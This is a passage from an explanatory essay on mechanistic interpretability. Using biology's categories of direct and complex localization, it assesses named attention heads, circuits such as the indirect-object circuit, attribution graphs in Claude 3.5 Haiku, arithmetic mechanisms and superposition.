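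2. At the new "urs", the **induction head** in the second layer attends to positions whose preceding token was also "urs". This leads it to the earlier "leys".
3. The induction head copies "leys" from there and raises its logit.

Without the first step, the induction head could not find the earlier "leys", because nothing there would match "urs". The mechanism therefore needs two heads, though the name "induction head" refers to only one of them.

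Elhage and colleagues tested whether the heads relied on familiar phrases by giving the model a repeated sequence of random tokens. The induction heads still attended to the correct tokens.

Completing a repeated pattern is therefore a good example of complex localization. One head passes on which token came before, and the other matches and copies. Each operation can be described separately and stays the same whatever the tokens are. An experiment in Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, supports this division. They changed the architecture so that heads could match against a mixture of each token and the one before it, which made a previous-token head unnecessary. Ordinary one-layer models never develop induction heads or much ability to learn from context, but those with this change did learn from context.

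Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In this mechanism, the first head finds the earlier "urs" and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. This also takes two heads but divides the task differently. The name "induction head" covers both mechanisms because Olsson and colleagues define it by the head's behaviour on repeated random tokens.

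### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues' much broader hypothesis was that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, because it has more text to draw on. They measured this as the difference in average loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Loss is a penalty that is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next.

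This hypothesis is close to a direct localization, since it assigns most of an ability to a single kind of part, although the heads in question lie in several layers. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and gave six arguments:

- **Timing.** In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss). Induction heads formed in the same period.
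- **Architecture.** The change that made previous-token heads unnecessary also made the improvement come earlier in models with two or more layers.
- **Ablation.** Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. In small models without MLPs, almost all of it seemed to come from these heads.
- **Generality.** In a model with 13 billion parameters, some induction heads did more than copy. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another matched lines of text by category, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about 65 percent of its attention on the correct earlier lines.
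- **Mechanism.** In small models, the weights reveal how induction heads work, and heads that work this way ought to improve the prediction of later tokens.
- **Continuity.** Large models resemble small ones on all these measurements, so the same mechanism may be at work.

Olsson and colleagues rated the strength of their own evidence:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
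|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"Medium" seems generous for the bottom right cell. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, so the claim depended mainly on timing and on the comparison with small models. They noted that the timing could have another explanation. Training may reach a point where later layers start to use the results of earlier ones, which could produce many useful kinds of head at once, and induction heads may only be the easiest to recognize.

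Later studies have found that other components matter too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head significantly impaired copying from context in three small models, but had weak or insignificant effects in the GPT-2 family. Removing the whole MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage. An MLP is much larger than one head, so the comparison is unequal, but it is still a reason not to credit attention alone. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes separate "context matching heads" that induction heads rely on for more complicated patterns. Removing these heads reduced how much the induction heads learned from the context.

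### Function-vector heads

In-context learning also commonly means working out a task from a few examples in the prompt (few-shot learning). Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model should answer "small". Researchers have found that the outputs of certain heads, averaged over many such prompts and added together, form a vector that represents the task. Adding this "function vector" to the model's activations on a prompt without examples makes the model give opposites.

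Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They scored induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens.

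The top 2 percent of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2 percent by function-vector score. Seven of the models had no overlap, and the rest had 5 to 15 percent. But a head with a very high score of one kind usually had a fairly high score of the other, so ablating many induction heads would also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations again and spared the top heads of the other kind. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

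In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did little more harm to few-shot accuracy than removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did serious harm. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew.

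So the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because "in-context learning" referred to two different phenomena. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar division. In all three models it compared, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. In two of them, removing induction heads did more harm to predictions late in a long text. Induction heads therefore explain few-shot learning in larger models poorly, but they still help models use a long context.

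Sparing the top heads of the other kind also has a drawback. If a head performs both functions, the experiment can't determine which one made it useful. Such heads may be common, because many function-vector heads begin as induction heads. In the Pythia models, which have public snapshots from throughout training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction helps models learn the later mechanism, but they also consider that these heads may continue to do both. Either way, a name that fits a head early in training may not fit it at the end.

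Function-vector heads do not perform few-shot learning by themselves either. They carry information about which task to do, such as giving antonyms, but some other component still has to find the opposite of "big".

Function-vector heads may not all help a model reach the correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied candidate heads in three Pythia models that had to infer a rule from four examples. Some heads supported the correct answer and others opposed it. In one case, removing the supporting heads lowered the model's preference for the correct answer by 0.25 nats, removing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both groups changed nothing. Ablating only the whole set would have made these heads seem irrelevant. However, the models chose the correct one of two labels only 55 to 61 percent of the time, so the computation Wang studied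 hardly worked. Wang also used a different method from Yin and Steinhardt to select heads, so the two sets may not be the same.

### A head that suppresses copying

Researchers tested most of these names on prompts chosen for the purpose. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) instead tried to describe what head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7) does across ordinary web text.

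Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components make the model likely to repeat "love". L10H7 then attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. Researchers studying how GPT-2 completes sentences with people's names had already noticed that L10H7 lowers the logit of the correct name, and they called it a "negative" version of the name-mover heads, which copy names to the output. On the new account, L10H7 suppresses any token that the model is about to copy, whether or not it is a name.

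To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything in its output except copy suppression. They kept its effect only for tokens that the model was already predicting, and only where the head lowered the logit of the token it attended to. They then calculated

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here D<sub>removed</sub> is how much the model's predictions change when the head loses its whole direct effect on the output, and D<sub>kept</sub> is how much they change when the head keeps only copy suppression. The share was 76.9 percent. The test used the head's actual attention weights, so it doesn't explain why the head suppresses a token strongly in one text and weakly in another. McDougall and colleagues also found signs of copy suppression in other models, but they did not work out the mechanism in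 those models.

L10H7 is the best candidate here for a direct localization, although its function is narrow and a second head, L11H10, also performs it. What L10H7 does can be described on its own and stays much the same across ordinary text. How much it contributes still depends on earlier components, because it has nothing to suppress unless they predict a repeated token.

One could also name L10H7 after a more distant effect. By one measure, it reduces the model's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. But calling it a "calibration head" might be like calling the resistor a hum suppressor. McDougall and colleagues caution that this effect on confidence may be incidental.

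### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that let a model find a fact in a long document. They hid a sentence in unrelated text, such as a recommendation to eat a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park, and then asked the model about it. They called a head a retrieval head if, for at least 10 percent of the words in the hidden sentence, the model wrote the word while the head's largest attention weight was on that word in the text. Only about 3 to 6 percent of heads met this threshold in models from four families.

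The score measures only attention, so Wu and colleagues also disabled the heads. With the top 50 disabled, about 5 percent of the total, every model scored below 50 percent on the test. The models still wrote fluently but made up answers. Disabling random heads did much less harm. Disabling retrieval heads also impaired step-by-step reasoning, but had little effect when a model answered directly from what it had learned in training. This contrast is good evidence that disabling the heads removes a specific function rather than damaging the model in general.

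Wu and colleagues noticed that some retrieval heads were active in every context and others only for certain words. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked which heads were active word by word. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads met the criterion at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads met it at least once. Disabling whichever heads were active at each step did far more harm than disabling a similar number from the fixed list of top scorers.

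This narrows what the name covers but does not show that the name is wrong. The reported overlap between the active heads and the top 20 on the fixed list implies that roughly eight or nine of the 13 heads active at a typical step were on the list. The ablation result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the procedure removes exactly the heads it has identified as attending to the right answer.

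To retrieve a fact, a model must also connect the question with the right sentence, not just copy the answer, and the retrieval score does not identify which components make that connection. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, found that models with fewer, wider heads retrieve better and have a higher proportion of retrieval heads. But the advantage remained when they froze the attention weights during training on long texts, which suggests that other components, such as the MLPs, had adapted to help.

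### What each name localizes

Whether a name is a direct localization depends on the function it assigns to the head:

| Name | Function | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic head | Translation | Label for where the head attends, and possibly one step |
| Induction head | Completing a repeated pattern | One of two steps in a complex localization |
| Induction head | In-context learning as a whole | Direct localization, well supported only in small models without MLPs |
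| Function-vector head | Few-shot learning | Probably one step, but the label depends on the tasks used to find the head |
| Copy-suppression head | Suppressing repeated tokens | Direct localization of a narrow function in GPT-2 Small, shared with a second head |
| Retrieval head | Finding a fact in a long text | Label for behaviour on chosen inputs, and probably one step |

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of choosing some tasks, finding the heads that matter for them, and naming the heads after the tasks. It argues that the resulting list of types hides how heads are related. *HydraHead* (2026) cites the work of Voita and others as evidence that heads are meaningful functional units. These positions are compatible, since a head can perform a definite operation and still have a misleading name, as L10H7 did.

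A more cautious approach is to describe only a head's effect on a given task. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) classifies heads as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant, and makes no claim about what operation they perform. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) goes much further and identifies "cognitive heads" for eight functions, including logical reasoning and decision making. Unlike Gall, its researchers tested their localizations by disabling the heads. But a head could be necessary for a test of logical reasoning because it does something much simpler, such as copying a number from the question. When Wu and colleagues disabled retrieval heads, for example, the models' reasoning went wrong because they missed information in the question.

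## Are circuits complex localizations?

Most named attention heads perform only one step of a longer process. A circuit is meant to cover the whole process, with particular components performing each step, which would make it a complex localization. The main circuit studies don't use Bechtel and Richardson's categories, so the classifications are again not the researchers' own.

### The indirect-object circuit

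Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 percent of the time, by an average of 3.56.

A simple procedure is enough for this task:

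1. Find all the names in the sentence.
2. Discard any name that appears twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues found the heads responsible by working backwards from the output. They first found the heads that directly raise the logit for "Mary", then the heads that influence where those heads attend, and so on. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to chosen later components but leaves its other effects alone. The replacement activations came from sentences with three names, none repeated.

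They arrived at 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token | 2 main ones | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 2 main ones | Detect the same repetition with the help of the previous-token heads |
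| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring this information to the last position, where it steers the name movers away from "John" (S stands for "subject") |
| Name-mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Copy the correct name if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues tested several of these descriptions separately. They calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. When they patched the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They also found that the heads that detect repetition mainly pass on where the repeated name is, not which name it is.

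This circuit is a complex localization in form. Different heads perform different subtasks, and their arrangement matters because the name movers need the S-inhibition heads' output to attend to the right name. One can describe a name mover's operation by itself, and the operation stays the same from one name to another. The S-inhibition heads fit less clearly. One can say they pass on the position of a repeated name, but this helps the circuit only because the name movers respond by attending elsewhere.

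The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model rules out "John" because that name is repeated, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

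### Backup heads, negative heads and MLPs

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5 percent, because the backup heads took over. Before the removal, four of the eight backup heads behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally and two favoured "John".

The backup heads' contribution therefore changes when other heads change, even if the text stays the same, as one would expect in an integrated system. However, the name movers are never removed in normal use, so this dependence may have little to do with how the model usually completes the sentence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the dependence comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors networks that can work without them. Someone who had only removed the name movers might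 have concluded, as Goltz did about areas of the cortex, that they had no special role.

The negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, don't fit the three-step procedure because they lower the logit of the correct answer, which none of the steps requires. McDougall and colleagues later identified both heads with copy suppression. A complex localization could include a fourth subtask, such as limiting the model's confidence, but then the original division of the task was incomplete.

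The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but when all the later ones were removed together, the model could not do the task at all. The later MLPs must therefore contribute something necessary that removing them one at a time would not have revealed.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit by itself by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three different names. They then judged the circuit by three criteria.

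**Faithfulness** means the circuit performs about as well as the whole model. The circuit's average logit difference was 3.10, or 87 percent of the model's 3.56.

A circuit is **complete** if it includes everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and either is enough. A researcher who finds only one of them has a faithful but incomplete circuit. Removing its heads from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission, because the circuit then has nothing left while the model still works. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test and compared the results. The circuit and the model stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that would cause the most disagreement, the difference reached 3.09, nearly as large as the circuit's entire score.

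Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary heads. For every head, there was a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of the model's original score. In some cases, this required first removing other heads that could do the same work.

Of the three results, completeness matters most for deciding which category fits. The sets that caused the largest gaps mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. So although the three-step account describes the intact model fairly well, it does not reliably predict what happens when several parts fail together.

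### What the scores measure

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the 87 percent figure depends heavily on how the test is run. When they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100 percent, so the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the full model's did. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from one other sentence instead of an average, and also when they ablated heads at every position in the text. Some choices gave scores below zero, which means the circuit's output favored the wrong name.

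Even the order of the arithmetic matters. In a made-up example with two sentences, suppose the results are as follows:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Second sentence | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2 | 125% |

Dividing the circuit's average difference by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80 percent, while averaging the two percentages gives 125 percent. The circuit is far from the model on both sentences, but neither figure shows this. Miller and colleagues found wide variation of this kind in the real circuit, where a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit is therefore faithful on average but not for many individual sentences.

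They conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. Replacing a head's output with an average over similar sentences removes information about which name is correct, but keeps the information that a name should come next. Replacing it with zero removes both. Researchers who use averages are therefore looking for the parts that determine which name the model outputs, while those who use zeros are also looking for the parts that make it output a name at all. As in biology, the description of the phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. The 87 percent therefore does not measure how decomposable GPT-2 Small is. The case for a complex localization depends more on the separate tests of what the heads do.

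### How to build an attribution graph

The indirect-object circuit consists of whole heads and leaves the MLPs unexplained. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did nearly the opposite. They divided the work of the MLPs into features and took the attention weights as given. Their method has six steps:

1. **Train a substitute for the MLPs.** The substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the MLPs output. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training encourages it to use only a few features at a time.
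2. **Put the substitute into the model.** The result is called the replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts.
3. **Correct the replacement for one prompt.** The researchers fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, they add the missing amount as an "error node". The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original output.
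4. **Calculate the connections.** With the attention weights fixed, the effects of earlier features on a later one simply add up. If feature *s* has activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature *t* has weight $w_{s \to t}$, its contribution is $a_s w_{s \to t}$. A diagram of these contributions is an attribution graph.
5. **Simplify the graph.** Removing the least influential features typically makes the graph about ten times smaller and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour it explains. The researchers then group related features by hand.
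6. **Test it on the original model.** They suppress or strengthen a group of features and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The evidence on whether the explanation is correct comes from step 6. Ameisen and colleagues found that the graphs predicted the effects of an intervention reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. The exact match in step 3 doesn't show that the explanation is correct, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss.

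### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might have memorized the answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

The graph contains evidence of both two-step reasoning and memorization. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin". The evidence for memorization, which is weaker, is a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

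The interventions support the two-step route. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those that promote capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento".

This is a branched complex localization. One group of features represents the state, another represents the request for a capital, and later features combine the two. The shortcut makes the classification less clear, because it also supports the same answer but skips one of the subtasks.

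### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues found a clearer division of labour when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another computes its last digit, 5, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. Together, the two results give 95.

The model cannot go directly from the two numbers to their sum in one step, because a feature responds to the sum of its inputs. Suppose a single feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, and we want it to mean "the sum is 5". Before the activation threshold, its response to each pair is one amount for the first number plus another for the second. Therefore

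$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If both terms on the left are above zero, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model needs an intermediate step, and features such as the one for 6 and 9 provide it.

Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 did not fully repeat this pattern. The model answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would give a last digit of 2.

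Since researchers can disturb one path without much effect on the other, the two paths are nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. They form a complex localization whose parts work in parallel rather than in a chain. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied, though the paths did not always have such separate tasks.

### How much do the graphs explain?

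Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are successes, so they can show that Claude 3.5 Haiku has some complex localizations but not that most of its abilities work this way.

Some failures come from the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in which the spelling and capitalization were scrambled. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace why the model refused.

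Other omissions come from holding the attention weights fixed. In one test, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph for the next word shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not why the model attended there. It therefore leaves out the work of the induction head, one of the best-understood examples of complex localization.

Fixing the attention weights may also make the model look more decomposable than it is, because it removes one way that components affect each other and makes the remaining effects additive. A graph without strong interactions is therefore weak evidence that the original model has none.

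### Does a graph localize an ability or trace one event?

An ability is something a system can do in many situations, but an attribution graph describes how a model processes a single prompt. By itself, the Dallas graph shows how the model arrived at "Austin" on one occasion, just as a record of one cell breaking down one molecule of glucose would describe a single event. The graph becomes evidence about an ability if the same parts perform the same operations on other prompts.

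The evidence is strongest for addition. Ameisen and colleagues examined features across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found the same general pattern of connections. Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 in very different texts. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

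In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group the features for prompts about capitals. They found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. This suggests that the Dallas example is typical, although groups with the right label could contain different features in different prompts.

Features often vary between prompts with the same answer. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared graphs of how a model represents concepts such as toxicity and found that they shared a core of features but otherwise varied from prompt to prompt. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines graphs from several phrasings of the same fact to reduce the noise from using only one.

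How much the circuits for a task overlap also depends on the size of their parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) built a separate circuit for each input and measured how much of it belonged to a common circuit for the task. For attention heads and whole MLPs, the median was 88.6 percent with one method and 78.4 percent with another. But circuits made of individual neurons mostly did not share neurons. Finding the same MLP in every circuit is therefore weak evidence of a common mechanism, because the circuits may use different neurons within it.

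The indirect-object circuit matches the model's average behavior across a whole task but often fails to match it on a particular sentence. An attribution graph has the opposite weakness. A convincing localization of an ability would have to match the model both on average and on individual sentences.

### Addition by rotation

Two other studies of addition disagree about what kind of method language models use. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the models represent a number *a* partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles:

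$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100$$

Each circle is like a clock with *T* hours. On the ten-hour clock, 36 falls at 6 and 59 falls at 9. Moving nine hours on from 6 gives 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. On the hundred-hour clock, the same procedure gives 95.

In one of the models, GPT-J, they divided the process into four steps:

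1. The model represents each number on its own token.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both representations to the last position.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a representation of the sum.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 turn this representation into the answer.

To test whether the model uses the circles, they patched in only this part of a number's representation. At the layer where this worked best, the patch restored the correct answer about 86 percent as strongly as patching in the whole representation. They could not find out exactly how the MLPs carry out step 3, the addition itself.

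At the level of heads and MLPs, this is a complex localization, because each group has its own subtask and the order matters. Step 3 itself may be closer to an emergent mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the input to every important neuron with the same kind of formula, a sum of waves, and only the numbers differ between neurons. In this respect the neurons resemble the units of a connectionist network. A better understanding of step 3 might still reveal smaller subtasks.

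### Addition by many rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including GPT-J, and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, a circuit of heads and MLPs accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on arithmetic problems. In the circuit's later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of this performance.

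Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of numbers in that range. Given 226 − 68, it helps promote 158. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to a particular last digit. No single rule is enough to determine the answer, but many of them support the correct one. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule, though they chose the types after looking at the neurons.

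Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and lowered it less on other problems. The remaining accuracy is what one would expect if several rules support each answer.

These neurons have recognizable subtasks, so the mechanism is not emergent. But it differs from most complex localizations because the order of their rules hardly matters. The rules' contributions add up, so the mechanism looks partly aggregative. It isn't fully aggregative, because the rules are not interchangeable. Removing a rule about even numbers harms different problems from removing a rule about results between 150 and 180.

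### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 5 follows a simple rule, and because its activity repeats every ten numbers, one can also describe it as a wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how the models represent numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues started from what individual neurons do.

Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that match many of the rules, but they suggest "Graph of Heuristics" as a better name because the rules build on one another. Simple features of the inputs lead to features of the sum, which lead to more precise ones. Ameisen and colleagues also see the paths for size and last digit as similar to the clocks. But some important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit a wave description. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that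 their algorithm may be only one of several methods a model uses together.

Addition is a complex localization at some level on both the clock account and the heuristics account. For classification, the accounts differ mainly in which parts have subtasks. Groups of layers have them on both accounts. Individual neurons also have them on the heuristics account, but the clock account leaves open whether they do.

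### Circuits in larger models

GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and Wang and colleagues already saw signs of more complicated behaviour in the next larger version. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that researchers still mostly look for circuits in a standard set of tasks, because suitable pairs of prompts are hard to prepare for others. It offers tools for doing this in models with billions of parameters. *ADAG* (2026) automates the description of attribution graphs and applies them to questions about capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, with further tests on Qwen3 32B.

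Larger models are not necessarily harder to decompose. Venkatesh (*Architecture, Not Scale*, 2026) compared circuits for identifying indirect objects, induction and factual recall in two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The circuits in Qwen2.5 models were much more concentrated than those in Pythia models of similar size. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their calculations, while Pythia uses standard attention. The result suggests the Qwen2.5 models are closer to decomposable for these tasks.

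In Qwen2.5 models above a certain size, the circuit for factual recall narrowed to a single bottleneck. A bottleneck may perform only one step of a process, as Warburg's enzyme did in respiration, so this one is not necessarily a direct localization of factual recall.

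## Are features localized parts or distributed patterns?

Attribution graphs represent a model's parts as features, so any localization based on these graphs depends on whether those features are real parts. Researchers first looked for features in single neurons but now usually look for them in patterns across many neurons. They disagree about whether there is one correct set of features.

### The sentiment neuron

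In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained an older kind of language model on 82 million Amazon reviews. The model had 4,096 units and read text roughly one character at a time. One unit tracked whether a review was favourable. Using this unit alone, they correctly classified 92.30 percent of the film reviews in a standard test, compared with 92.88 percent using all 4,096 units. When they held the unit at a positive value while the model was writing, it wrote mostly favourable reviews, and when they held it at a negative value, it wrote mostly unfavourable ones. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes the unit as containing "almost all of the sentiment signal".

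This was a direct localization of sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested it by deleting the sentiment neuron and training a new classifier on the remaining units. Accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 92.28 to 91.77 percent, and on a set of shorter reviews it rose slightly. On the shorter reviews, 100 units chosen at random usually did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The neuron was therefore a convenient place to read sentiment, but not the only one. The experiment tested what a classifier could learn from the other units, not what the model used when it wrote, so the intervention by Radford and his colleagues is still good evidence that the neuron influenced the writing.

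Most neurons are harder to match to a single concept. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image-recognition network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs polysemantic.

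### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition could explain why polysemantic neurons are so common. A network that represents more features than it has neurons can't give each feature its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, studied this in small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. In the notation of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), such a network computes

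$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Here *x* lists how active each feature is. Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature, so *Wx* is the compressed version of *x*. Multiplying by $W^\top$ measures how far the compressed vector points in each feature's direction. The network then adds the constants *b*, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero.

Suppose there are three features and two neurons, and *b* is zero. The network could give two features a neuron each and ignore the third. Or it could place all three directions 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

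| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only B is active, the network measures 1 for B and −0.5 for both A and C. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the output is exactly right. If A and B are both active, the network measures 0.5 for each instead of 1. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the network recovers none of them. These errors come from interference, which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines as feature directions not being at right angles.

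Interference does little harm if features are rarely active together. If each of the three is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 0.7 percent. A network that ignored C would make a mistake on 5 percent. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a small network with two dimensions represented only the two most important features when features were often active, but represented five, arranged as a pentagon, when they were rare enough. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so each feature produces a false reading of about 0.31 for its neighbours. ReLU does not remove positive errors, so the network needs a negative *b* to cancel them, which also weakens the correct readings.

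### Distributed over neurons, localized in other coordinates

In the example with three features, B is spread over both neurons, and each neuron helps to represent more than one feature. This is a distributed representation in the connectionists' sense. But B also has a single direction. Multiplying the first neuron's value by −0.5 and the second's by 0.87, then adding the results, gives one number that measures B. If we describe the network by numbers like this one instead of by its neurons, B has its own coordinate, although the network itself has not changed.

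A feature is localized or distributed only relative to a choice of parts. It can be spread over thousands of neurons and still be a single component in another set of coordinates. As with NETtalk, failing to find a feature in any single neuron may only mean that neurons are the wrong choice of parts.

When a localization fails, interpretability researchers who replace neurons with directions change the parts but keep the phenomenon they are explaining. This resembles reconstituting the phenomena, except that reconstitution changes the phenomenon itself, as when biochemists stopped treating metabolism as heat production.

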